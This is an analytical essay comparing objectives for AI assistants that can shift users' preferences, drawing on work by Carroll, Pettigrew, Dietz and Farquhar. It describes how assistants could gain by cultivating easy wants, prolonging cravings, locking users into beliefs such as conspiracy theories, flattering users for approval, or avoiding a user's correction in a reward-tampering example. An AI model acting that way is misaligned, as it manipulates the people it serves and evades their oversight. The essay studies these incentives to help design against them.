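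A user with no settled view gets much less protection. Suppose they neither like nor dislike puzzles, and all their selves would score a life without puzzles at m. If acquiring a taste for them raises the future self's score to m + 2, and that self has weight β, the average rises to m + 2β, which is an improvement for any positive β. The weight is likely to be high, since a mild taste for puzzles hardly changes the user's values. Weighting by closeness can make prolonging the craving for sweets even easier to justify, because a future self who still has the craving has more in common with the present user than one who has lost it.

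An assistant that recalculates the weights each year could also move the user far from their original values through small steps, each to a self with similar values. Fixed weights would stop the recalculation, but Pettigrew thinks the only really principled fixed weights are equal ones, which bring back the Stoic objection. When weights change over time, a person can make two trades that each look good at the time and end up worse off than if they had made neither. Pettigrew argues that this doesn't make the person irrational, but a designer still would not want the assistant to propose such trades.

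The result depends mostly on the choice of weights, which the theory leaves largely open. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. She imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity. Weighting by closeness to her present self favors the portraits, though it seems at least reasonable to give more weight to her later, more generous values. Burri adds that the theory can allow for this by including moral considerations in the weights. A company that included them would have to judge which of its users' values were better. Weighting by closeness can also harm a 25-year-old who never thinks about retirement, because their wants at 70 will get little weight if their values are very different by then.

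A further problem is that the recommendation can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. In Pettigrew's example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. At every stage, given what the parent then believes, adopting scores 2 overall and not adopting scores 1, so averaging the overall scores favors adopting. But the parent's feelings about each kind of child shift as evidence about Sophie comes in. If we first average the scores that the parent's selves at different times give each detailed possibility, and then apply the probabilities, adopting scores 0 and the recommendation reverses.

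Pettigrew responds by describing outcomes in enough detail that no past, present or possible future self would care about anything left out. An assistant that can create wants would therefore have to anticipate everything the user might ever be brought to care about.

### Putting different selves on one scale

Averaging also requires the selves' scores to be on a common scale. Economists can measure how strongly someone wants an outcome by the gambles they would accept to get it. If a person is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of their best outcome and a 40% chance of their worst, the sure outcome lies 60% of the way up their scale. This method does not measure how one person's scale compares with another's, or one self's with a later self's.

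The Zero-One Rule sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, which removes the assistant's incentive to make the user score every option higher. In Carroll and colleagues' example of such influence, if inaction and influence are the only two outcomes, both versions of the person would score inaction at 1 and influence at 0 under this rule.

Pettigrew rejects the rule because imagining new possibilities can change a person's scores. Michael keeps thinking of more horrible things that could happen, and each new worst case raises the score of everything else. If his scale runs from −100 to 100, an ordinary day at 0 is rescaled to 0.5. Once he has imagined something at −300, the same day becomes 0.75. Kimmy keeps imagining more wonderful possibilities, so her scores fall. An assistant following this rule could therefore raise its score by describing worse disasters to the user, or stop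 it from falling by keeping the user from hearing about better lives.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend two versions of the scaling. They start from Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of apparently reasonable conditions, and they relax one condition at a time. One version scales each individual's scores by the best and worst options currently available. The other uses the best and worst of all the options possible in the setting, available or not. In both versions, the best option is the one with the highest total of scaled scores.

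Peitler and Schlag apply the first version to one person's successive selves, who divide a fixed stock of goods over time. Each self cares about its own consumption and, to a lesser extent, about later consumption, but is indifferent to the past. The rule then recommends consuming more in later periods, because earlier selves also value that consumption. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether people are indifferent to their past.

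The second version could solve the problem with Michael, as long as the designer lists the possibilities in advance and users cannot add to them by imagining new ones. The first version is easier to exploit. Suppose a user rates an evening at home 0, a puzzle 6 and a concert 10. With all three available, the puzzle scores 0.6. If the assistant lets the concert sell out, the puzzle scores 1. Peitler and Schlag designed the rule to compare the options on one menu, but an assistant that added up scores across evenings would gain by letting the better options become unavailable.

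Both versions take the selves' preferences as given. If an assistant can change those preferences, it can raise the score under either version by cultivating wants that are easy to satisfy. A self who is indifferent among all the options scores 0 whatever happens. If that self acquires even the slightest preference for what they are already getting, the score rises to 1. The scaling ignores how strong the preference is, so an assistant could get the maximum score for a user who barely cares about anything.

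### Discounting and shorter horizons

Easily satisfied wants can add more points over a longer life, so a designer might make later years count for less. The table shows the gains when the first year counts in full and each later year counts for a fixed percentage less than the year before.

| Yearly discount | Help with the novel | Creating the taste for puzzles | Prolonging the craving |
|---|---|---|---|
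| 0% | 40 | 80 | 190 |
| 5% | 32 | 35 | 77 |
| 10% | 26 | 20 | 40 |
| 20% | 18 | 10 | 16 |

Help with the novel scores higher than the puzzle at a discount of about 6% a year, and higher than the craving at about 17%. Creating the taste and prolonging the craving still add points at those rates, so an assistant with time for everything would do all three. Discounting also sharply reduces the weight of foreseeable wants. For a 25-year-old, having enough money at 70 counts for about a tenth of its full value at a 5% discount, and less than one twenty-thousandth at 20%.

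A designer could instead have the assistant plan only a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can reduce influence. A system cannot learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its planning horizon. It may also have too little time to make up for the initial loss from influencing someone, which is the reverse of the effect in their theorem about long horizons.

A short horizon can also create incentives, because it leaves out later losses of reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings a recommender system more reward at once but leaves users disillusioned with its recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks only one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it, which was part of YouTube's motivation for exploring longer horizons.

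An assistant that planned one evening at a time could sustain the craving for sweets without any long-term plan. When the craving was fading, mentioning dessert would revive it, and the user would satisfy it within the hour. The assistant would gain points that evening and have the same reason to do it again the next. It would have much less reason to help with the novel, because a chapter drafted tonight might not lead to a satisfied want for ten years.

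## Leaving out wants that the assistant caused

The strength, duration and satisfaction of a want do not show whether the user would have had it without the assistant. A designer can account for this by counting only wants with the right origin. Carroll and colleagues analyze three such objectives. The first uses the user's initial preferences, the second uses the no-assistant baseline, and the third forbids any departure from that baseline. The table shows what the assistant gains from four actions under each objective. In the last column, the novel has only a one-in-five chance of success even with help.

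| Rule | Helping with the novel | Creating the taste for puzzles | Prolonging the craving | Talking the user out of a hard novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sum | 40 | 80 | 190 | 48 |
| Initial preferences | 160 | 0 | 380 | −128 |
| No-assistant baseline | 40 | 0 | 0 | −32 |
| No departure from the baseline | 40, if allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Serving the user's initial preferences

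The initial-reward objective scores the whole future by the preferences the user has when the assistant starts work. In the notation of the Dynamic Reward MDP, it is the sum of R<sub>θ0</sub> over all times, where θ<sub>0</sub> is the user's first state of mind. For a list of wants, the score is

V<sub>0</sub> = Σ w<sub>0</sub> × T × s

where w<sub>0</sub> is the strength of a want at the start and T is the number of years the user has left. Assistants that adapt to individual users already follow something close to this rule. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, they take the preferences they have inferred so far as their target.

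The taste for puzzles scores nothing, because the user doesn't have it at the start. Talking the user out of the novel loses points, because the initial ambition still counts after the user drops it. So the rule passes tests 1 and 3. It fails test 5, because a 25-year-old who never thinks about retirement has no initial want for money at 70.

It also fails test 2, and by a wider margin than the lifetime sum does. Suppose the craving for sweets fades after two years and the user stops eating them. The initial preference was for sweets every evening, so the first two years count as good and the other 38 as bad, for a score of 10 − 190 = −180. If the user eats sweets for all 40 years, the score is 200. The easiest way to get someone to eat sweets every evening is to keep them craving sweets, so the assistant gains 380 points by prolonging the craving.

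The craving is conditional, like the wish to swim when the moon rises. The person wants it satisfied only if they still have it, so an evening without it should score 0 rather than −5. That correction alone still leaves a gain of 190, because each extra evening of satisfied craving earns points. But someone with a purely conditional want is indifferent between having it satisfied and not having it at all, so both should score 0 and only an unmet craving should lose points. The assistant then gains nothing by prolonging the craving.

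Ambitions and ideals are often unconditional, so it can make sense to judge a person's later years by the ambitions and ideals they hold today. A designer would have to sort each user's wants into conditional and unconditional ones, which people seldom do for themselves. The reward functions in Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent the difference, because they score events and the assistant's actions without regard to what the person wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the reward functions to score preference changes directly.

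### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for when an assistant keeps someone attached to the preferences they started with. They adapt the term from debates about whether advanced AI could make a whole society's values permanent. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best policy under the initial-reward objective is to show him conspiracy theories forever, and to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist if he happens to recover.

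Asking Bob again every year may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to stay one. The paper describes a similar risk with a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even though the client would have come to question them.

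Lock-in can also work by preventing new experiences. Carroll and colleagues discuss a cooking video game in which a player comes to enjoy whatever task they do. At first, the player cares only about the team's score and about delivering plates of soup. When they wander into a far corner, they could easily carry an onion back to the pot, which would raise the score. But they would then come to enjoy carrying onions and deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences therefore has a reason to block their way to the onions. An assistant could have the same reason to steer a user away from the cello, so the rule can fail test 4.

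A designer might update the target continually so that the assistant always plans by the user's current preferences. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the result depends on whether the agent takes future updates into account when it plans. In the paper's example, an agent's reward function wrongly favors collecting rocks, and a user will correct it to favor diamonds if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees this change avoids the user, because after the correction it would stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current target will last forever has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Planning this way removes the motive for lock-in, but it also means the assistant doesn't prepare for wants it could have foreseen.

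### The writer's curse

An assistant that serves only a user's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with the "writer's curse", an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life. An assistant that maximizes the initial-reward objective pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he scores every later step at −10.

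In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Charlie now drinks the two units he originally wanted, but he is more anxious and still falls short of his new target. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but is −5 by his new ones.

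In both cases, the person's preferences change as a result of getting what they first wanted. Some people would think the assistant was right to help Derek try poetry, since it was his greatest ambition. Keeping him at it after he wants to stop is harder to defend. If the assistant instead updates its target to match his current preferences, it stops encouraging him once he dislikes being a poet.

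### Scoring by the no-assistant baseline

People's preferences change without any help from an assistant, so a designer could let the target change in the same way. Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective scores what happens at each time by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the assistant had done nothing:

Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | inaction) × R<sub>θ</sub>(what happens at t)

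The inner sum covers every state of mind the person might have been in, weighted by its probability. For a list of wants, this means using each want's strength and duration on the baseline, and how fully it is actually satisfied.

In the worked example, the craving counts for two years and scores 10, whether or not the assistant prolongs it. The taste for puzzles never counts. The novel counts for ten years even if the assistant talks the user out of it, so abandoning it lowers its score from 40 to −80. The rule passes tests 1 to 3 here. It also passes test 5, because the baseline includes the wants the user can be expected to have at 70.

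*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for training a system this way. To evaluate an action, the system first predicts how the user's preferences would develop after a default action. It then predicts the action's other effects and scores them by those predicted preferences. The score doesn't depend on how the action would change the user's preferences, so the system has no incentive to control them.

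The system may still change preferences as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues' method is therefore safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are this stable, and they cite a simulated recommender system in Farquhar and colleagues' own paper as evidence. Derek's case supports their doubt. Without the assistant he would never try poetry and would keep his ambition, so an assistant with the natural-shifts objective also pushes him into a life he hates.

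Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested baseline preferences on simulated users. They trained one recommender only for engagement and another on the sum of three scores, which rated the same choices by users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed without the system. The second recommender got about 30% less engagement (5.28 against 7.49), but its choices scored 4.57 by the baseline preferences, compared with −1.09 for the first recommender's. The researchers designed the simulation so that steering users' preferences would increase engagement, so the result shows that this training can work, but not how often real systems need it.

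Adding scores in this way reduces the incentive without removing it. If a designer added the lifetime sum to the two other scores, creating the taste for puzzles would still gain 80 points. Help with the novel would gain 240, so an assistant with time for only one would help with the novel, but an assistant with time for both would also create the taste for puzzles.

### What the baseline costs

Nobody can observe the life a user would have led without the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects their method needs, so the designer has to rely on a model of how users change. The problem grows with time. After 20 years, the assistant would be serving the estimated tastes of a hypothetical version of the user who had never used it.

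The baseline also includes everyone else's influence. If advertising would sustain the user's craving for sweets for 40 years anyway, the craving counts for all 40 years, and the assistant earns 200 points by serving it. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues starts from a more demanding ideal, in which users know all the available content and fully control how their preferences develop. No data could show what such users would want, so the researchers approximated the ideal with a recommender that picks items at random. This removes the effect of the recommender's selection, but not the influence of whoever produced the content.

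The assistant earns nothing for new interests that the user welcomes, and it may lose points by helping with them. Suppose that practicing the cello lowers the chance of a good novel from 0.75 to 0.7, which loses 8 points. The wish to find an instrument is on the baseline. If that wish has strength 3 and would last a year, granting it instead of refusing it gains 6 points. The assistant scores 2 points more by refusing, because the years of enjoyment that would follow don't count. The rule passes test 4 only if the new interest doesn't interfere with older ones.

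It fails test 6 outright, because once the user loves the cello, arranging a good lesson earns the assistant nothing. The rule can also bind the user to wants they have dropped for good reasons. Suppose a user gives up the novel after the assistant honestly tells them the odds. In the baseline case they would still want to write it, so the assistant has a reason to keep promoting it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same drawback in agents that predict what their users would have asked for had the agent followed a fixed, safe policy. Such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under that policy.

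An objective that leaves out wants the assistant caused ignores them even when they are frustrated. If the assistant instils the hopeless wish for film stardom, it loses 256 points under the lifetime sum but none under the natural-shifts objective. Under the second objective, it has no reason to avoid instilling the wish by accident, though it also has no reason to do so on purpose. A designer could count caused wants only when they are frustrated, but the assistant would then lose points by helping with the cello, as it would under antifrustrationism.

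### Forbidding any departure from the baseline

A stricter rule makes the baseline a condition that the assistant must meet. Under the constrained objective that Carroll and colleagues propose, the assistant maximizes real-time reward, but may use only policies for which

P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, … | policy) = P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, … | inaction)

In words, the user's states of mind must have exactly the same probabilities as if the assistant had done nothing. Real-time reward is then safe to maximize, because the assistant can raise it only by serving wants, not by changing them, so Derek's assistant doesn't change what he wants.

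But a state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as wants. An assistant that explains how to fix a weak chapter changes what the user knows, and a better draft makes the user more hopeful. Read strictly, the rule permits help with the novel only if the help doesn't change the user's state of mind at all. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy. For instance, Diana's trainer never nudges her to exercise.

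The designer could apply the condition only to wants. The assistant could then explain things, but it would have to avoid any explanation that made the user keener on writing, and it could never help them find an instrument they came to love. The restriction that lets the rule pass the first three tests therefore makes it fail the fourth. Kanwal and Tran conclude more generally that robustness to preference change makes alignment trivial unless the designer also has a standard for judging which changes are good.

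Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an assistant that has no reason to influence preferences from one that tries to hold them constant. If a user happens to develop a taste for puzzles that isn't in the baseline, an assistant scored by the baseline has no reason to encourage or discourage it, but one that tries to restore the baseline has a reason to get rid of it.

### Excluding desires by cause, actuality or date

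A fixed baseline fails test 6 because it never counts a want that the assistant caused, even after the want exists. Dietz looks for a theory of well-being that avoids this problem, in which creating a satisfied desire doesn't benefit a person but satisfying the desire once it exists does.

The theory could exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause. Candidates include artificially aroused desires, such as wanting a vacuum-powered haircutting device because of an infomercial, and adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. Dietz objects that getting what you want still benefits you even if the desire came from hypnosis. The assistant would also still gain from creating desires by approved means. If offering someone puzzles over breakfast is an acceptable way to introduce them, the assistant gains the full 80 points for creating the taste. It could also still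 gain 48 points by talking the user out of a hard novel, because the rule excludes wants based on their cause, and this want would no longer exist.

Actualism instead evaluates every possible course of events by the desires the person actually has. Suppose the assistant creates the taste for puzzles and then supplies them. The user now actually wants puzzles, so supplying them scores 80. But supplying the same puzzles without creating the taste would also have scored 80, because actualism applies the user's actual wants to that possibility too. Creating the taste therefore adds nothing to the score.

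This doesn't help an assistant that is still deciding, because which wants are actual depends on its choice. If it creates the taste, then judged by the resulting wants, creating it scores 80 and doing nothing would have scored −80. If it doesn't create the taste, every option scores 0. An assistant that compares the score it will get in each case will create the taste. Dietz makes the same objection from the point of view of an agent who has not yet chosen. Actualism also implies, strangely, that the assistant would have benefited the user by supplying puzzles the user didn't want. Eden Lin points out that, on this theory, someone could be well off in a world where all the desires they have there are frustrated.

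The third proposal excludes future desires. A taste for puzzles counts for nothing until the user has it. This is the philosophical counterpart of planning by the user's present preferences, and it likewise fails test 5 and the case of the bystander who orders a book in advance. Dietz adds that it makes self-sacrifice hard to explain. If the best life for you is the one you now most want, then someone who most wants to give up everything for others seems to give up nothing. The same life can also rank differently on different dates under this theory, even if nothing about that life is in dispute.

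### Choice-relative desire satisfactionism

The bystander and the hypnotist both act before the desire exists, but only the hypnotist decides whether it will exist, so the date of a desire seems to be the wrong test. Dietz therefore considers choice-relative desire satisfactionism. On this view, satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the perspective of someone judging at a given time, only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what the judge does then.

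While the assistant is deciding whether to introduce the user to puzzles, the taste for them doesn't count. Once the user has that taste, the assistant does count a good puzzle as a benefit. The rule also counts the money a 25-year-old will want at 70. It passes tests 1, 5 and 6, at least if we consider each decision separately.

Tests 2 and 3 need a more exact rule. The craving for sweets exists regardless of tonight's decision, so the assistant could claim the full 190 points for prolonging it. The designer could prevent this by excluding any future years of a want that depend on the decision. But if the assistant could talk the user out of the novel, it would also have to ignore the future years of the user's wish for the novel, and would have no reason to help with it. The more influence the assistant had, the fewer of the user's wants would count.

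A better version restarts the no-assistant baseline at each decision, counting the user's wants as they would develop if the assistant did nothing from then on. Calculations by Carroll and colleagues show a weakness in this version. The system leaves Bob alone if he is in his natural state, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, he wants to see more conspiracy material, so the system shows it to him. This keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and the same calculation applies at the next step. Dessert can work the same way. Serving it tonight satisfies a craving the user already has. If it also prolongs the craving, the user may still have it in 40 years, even though the assistant never got credit for prolonging it.

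Dietz's own objections are to the theory of well-being, which oddly makes the quality of someone's life depend on who is judging it and when. People differ in how much they can influence each other's desires, so your life might be going well from a stranger's perspective and badly from a close friend's, even if they agree on all the facts. The theory also excludes a created desire only from its creator's perspective at the time. A bystander, or the creator looking back, should regard the creation as a benefit, and so should the person whose desire it is, if they had no control over acquiring it. The assistant would then see no benefit in giving the user a taste for puzzles, even though the user would be right to see one, which Dietz calls a weird kind of paternalism.

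### Splitting creation from service

The choice-relative rule ignores a want at one moment and counts it at the next, so an assistant may be able to raise its score by creating wants. Suppose a designer awards points each day from that day's perspective and trains the assistant to maximize the total. Introducing puzzles earns nothing on the first day, but serving the new taste earns points every day after that, for a total of almost 80. Reinforcement learning favors the policy with the highest total, so the assistant learns to introduce puzzles. To prevent this, the designer has to score all the later consequences of a decision from the perspective of that decision.

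A system that makes each decision separately can still learn to create wants if the company retrains it on the results. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Each round of retraining updates the predictions to reflect how sessions develop under the latest policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Similarly, an assistant that chose suggestions by their predicted effect on a year's satisfaction would learn to create wants that are easy to satisfy, unless the designer removed the satisfaction of those wants from the data.

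The assistant can also create a want so gradually that no single decision matters. Say a taste for puzzles forms after about 20 breakfasts with them, and the assistant offers puzzles at 30. Skipping any one offer wouldn't stop the taste from forming, so the choice-relative rule counts the taste at every breakfast, including the first.

Two systems could also divide the work, with a recommender creating the taste and the assistant serving it. The assistant is then in the bystander's position, so the taste counts toward its score. If the recommender follows the same rule and earns only its own points, it still has no reason to create the taste. But if a company trains both systems on their combined score, the assistant's 80 points reward the recommender too. The designer can prevent this by treating systems that share a reward as a single decision-maker. An unrelated confectioner could still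 profit by creating a craving, and under any rule that passes test 6, the assistant would earn points for satisfying it.

Judging the assistant's whole policy against a fixed baseline prevents it from gaining by creating a want first and serving it later, but fails test 6. A designer could instead give credit for serving created wants and penalize the assistant for creating them. Suppose the penalty for creating the taste for puzzles is 80. Creating and serving the taste then scores 80 − 80 = 0, the same as leaving the user alone. Creating and neglecting it scores −80 − 80 = −160, so once the taste exists, the assistant scores higher by serving it. This passes both tests 1 and 6, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the score the assistant can expect from serving the want. Setting the penalty still requires an estimate of what the user would otherwise have wanted.

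### Dorsey's practical rule

Dorsey changes the theory of what we have reason to do, but not the theory of well-being. Dorsey accepts that new satisfied desires make a person better off, or raise their "welfare score", but argues that a person has a prudential reason (one based on their own good) to do something only if it promotes what they want independently of doing it. What is good for the person is the thing they want, such as a finished novel, rather than the state of having a satisfied desire.

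Dietz notes that the account extends naturally to helping other people. An assistant that followed it would have a reason to help with the novel but none to create the taste for puzzles. If it created the taste anyway, it would then have a reason to supply puzzles. This isn't odd in the way choice-relative well-being is, because reasons already belong to particular agents at particular times. An assistant that applied the rule to one decision at a time could still create the taste over 30 breakfasts.

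Dorsey adapts an example of Arneson's in which someone dreams of Olympic-quality achievements in sport but will have mixed success in pursuing them. A pill would make the person want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which they could easily achieve. Dorsey thinks settling for this would be a "terrible tragedy", and that people don't owe it to themselves to take the pill even if it would raise their welfare score.

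Dietz agrees that there is a reason not to take the pill, but denies that the example supports Dorsey's combination of views. Anyone who finds the pill a tragedy surely thinks it would make the person worse off. If it would make them better off, it is hard to see why they would have no reason, based on their own good, to take it. Dorsey could discuss only reasons and not how well off people are. But a prudential reason is by definition one that concerns a person's well-being, and Dietz thinks giving up judgments about who is well or badly off would depart too far from common sense.

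An assistant's objective doesn't have to be a complete theory of the user's good, so a designer could appeal to autonomy to justify leaving out wants that the assistant caused. But if created desires do make people better off, Dietz thinks we must concede that we ought to create them when doing so doesn't conflict with satisfying existing ones. The daily puzzle is such a case, because it doesn't interfere with the novel.

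## Requiring the user's approval of new wants

Under the rules that exclude wants the assistant caused, it makes no difference what the user thinks about acquiring them. A designer could instead count a want that the assistant created or prolonged only if the user approves of having it. The cello would then count, because the user went looking for an instrument, but a craving the user dislikes would not.

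Parfit's remedy for the addiction case is to count only your global preferences about your life as a whole, such as the preference not to be an addict. Your desire for the drug each morning doesn't count separately, because you already took it into account when you formed your view of life as an addict.

Counting only global preferences makes weak objections much more powerful. The craving for sweets then has no weight of its own, so even a mild preference for a life without it is enough to stop the assistant from prolonging it. In the lifetime sum, the wish to be free of the craving needs a strength of at least 2.5.

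Many users have no view of their life as a whole that bears on a daily puzzle. On Parfit's theory, the assistant then gains nothing by creating a taste for the puzzle or by serving that taste once it exists, so the theory passes test 1 but fails test 6. A designer might fix this by assuming that everyone has a global preference for getting what they want from day to day. But that would make every local want count again, including the taste for puzzles.

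Parfit also counts the preferences people would have in other lives open to them, since someone might be content whichever life they chose. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, staying in gives him the better evening. By the same reasoning, an assistant could make the puzzle-filled life better by making the user very glad to lead it. The addiction case avoids this problem only because Parfit stipulates that the addict will always regret the addiction. If the drug also made the addict proud of needing it, global preferences might favor the injection.

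### Cultivating approval

Arneson, who imagined the taste-changing pill, remarked that higher-order desires (desires about one's own desires) can themselves be easy to satisfy. For example, loving puzzles is enough to satisfy the wish to be a puzzle lover.

Suppose a created want counts only if the user approves of it. Over several weeks, the assistant introduces puzzles and remarks that the user has the sort of mind that needs a daily challenge. The user develops a taste for puzzles, with strength 2, and a wish to be a puzzle lover, with strength 1, and both last 40 years. Because the wish amounts to approval, the taste counts and scores 80. If higher-order desires also earn points, the wish adds 1 × 40 × 1 = 40, so requiring approval has raised the gain from 80 to 120.

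The designer could treat the wish as a condition that earns no points itself. The gain is then 80 again, minus the effort of inducing the wish. If the user also had to approve of the wish, the assistant would just have to induce that approval too.

Approval can also change without anyone trying to change it. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who values close friends and volunteer work above raising a child, and who prefers to be a person with those values. If they adopt a child, they will probably come to value raising the child more, and to prefer being someone who does. Their higher-order preferences change along with their first-order ones, so whether they approve of the new values depends on whether they are asked before or after the change.

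### Asking afterwards

One reason to ask afterwards is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues define a "final reward" objective, which scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end:

Σ<sub>t</sub> R<sub>θH</sub>(what happens at t)

Here θ<sub>H</sub> is the person's state of mind at the end of the period. The objective ignores all earlier evaluations, so Carroll and colleagues consider it even more open to influence than real-time reward. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist becomes worthwhile after one step under final reward, rather than three under real-time reward, because natural Bob's objection no longer counts.

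This objective scores each want by multiplying its strength at the end of life by the full 40 years and by its satisfaction. Helping with the novel scores 0 because the user no longer has that want at the end. Prolonging the craving for sweets scores 5 × 40 × 1 = 200. The assistant could also give puzzles to an indifferent user for 39 years and create a taste for them in the last year. The user would then look back with approval on all 40 years of puzzles, which would score 80.

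Carroll and colleagues see a similar risk in standard chatbot training. Without special precautions, the model may learn to win people's approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

A similar problem affects a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without removing any options, such as listing healthy dishes first in a cafeteria. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test can fail when the nudge changes people's values. In Pettigrew's version of the problem, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone who is firmly against adopting a child to adopt one. The new parent comes to love the child so much that they are glad the government used these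 methods, even after learning about them.

### Asking beforehand

If the assistant needs the user's approval in advance, it cannot secretly change a want and rely on the user to be pleased later. It must ask about the change in wants as well as its results. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, distinguishes limited preferences, which compare situations while the person's preferences stay the same, from extended preferences, which also compare having different preferences. Two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes might have the same limited preferences but different extended ones, because only one would gladly give up the taste for fine food in exchange for a love of music.

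Voorhoeve thinks any theory based on preference satisfaction should use extended preferences, because people care about what they value. Commitment to art includes wanting to keep appreciating it, and loving someone includes wanting to keep loving them. A person who ranked possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy would lack such commitments. This is a serious objection to an assistant that ranks preferences that way for the user.

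But extended preferences can change too. Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the artist rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life, including the banker's values, at 0.3. If he made the change, he would rate his new life at 1. If we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, the change is an improvement from 0.8 to 1, but this method ignores his present interest in remaining an artist. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, the change is a decline from 0.8 to 0.3, but this method holds him to an artist's values even after he has given them up. An assistant following the second method would have a reason to turn the contented banker back into an artist.

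Weighting each set of preferences by how long he held it doesn't avoid the problem. If he was an artist for 30 years and a banker for 10, evening classes to restore his taste for art could count as good for him even though he now sees no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard of welfare might work better if it used a list of goods that people with different values can recognize, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavors. The list would include conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want. A company using such a list would have to make some of the judgments about a good life that the desire theory seemed to let it avoid.

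The case for requiring a user's earlier approval is stronger when the change in preferences is temporary. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that, once logged on, they will want to stay for thirty. They can install an app that cuts them off after five. Pettigrew notes that we tend to side with the earlier self in such cases, partly because the original preference soon returns. We are less inclined to do so when someone's values change permanently, as they may after adopting a child. A user might reasonably ask an assistant never to mention dessert, even on evenings when they crave it. It would be harder to justify refusing puzzles to someone who has loved them for twenty years on the grounds that they once said they didn't want to develop a taste for them.

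The assistant could also influence the user before asking for approval. To prevent this, the designer could ask what the user would have approved of on the no-assistant baseline, but nobody can observe that either.

### Asking an idealized self

A designer might instead rely on what the user would approve of if they were calm, fully informed and free of reasoning errors. This is an example of what Carroll and colleagues call "privileged reward", in which the designer chooses one state of mind, θ*, as the correct one and scores every step by it. They accept that this works if the chosen preferences lead to good behavior, but choosing them requires a judgment about values. The method can also give the system a reason to move the user away from θ*, as in the case of Derek the poet.

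More information may not settle whether to acquire a taste. A fully informed user who has no taste for puzzles may see no reason to acquire one, while a fully informed puzzle lover is glad to have it, and neither is mistaken. Voorhoeve's artist and banker disagree in the same way, even though Voorhoeve stipulates that both sets of preferences result from ideal deliberation with all the relevant information.

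An idealized self might also approve of a want that is easy to satisfy. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he could do valuable work in applied mathematics. If the man would still prefer counting after learning all the facts, a theory based on informed preferences could imply that counting is better for him.

Idealization also requires a theory of rationality. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) considers someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but cares so little about their retired self that they would rather keep the £60. Whether their idealized self would approve of a nudge toward the higher payment depends on whether it is irrational to discount the future so heavily, and experts disagree about that. Pettigrew would nearly always use the person's own conception of rationality,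 unless they hold it because of misleading evidence. An assistant that can change the user's conception of rationality could therefore also change what their idealized self approves.

### Pettigrew's test for nudges that change values

Asking people both before and after the change seems to offer more protection. It would block the covert campaign for adoption, since the person opposed it beforehand. But Pettigrew shows that approval at both times is not enough. The table gives scores for two people deciding whether to adopt. Each would keep their present scores if they remained child-free.

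| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before choosing | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adopting both before and after doing it. But they will score the resulting life at only 12, whereas they would have scored a child-free life at 120 while living it. Pettigrew thinks it would be better for them to stay child-free and put up with a slight regret.

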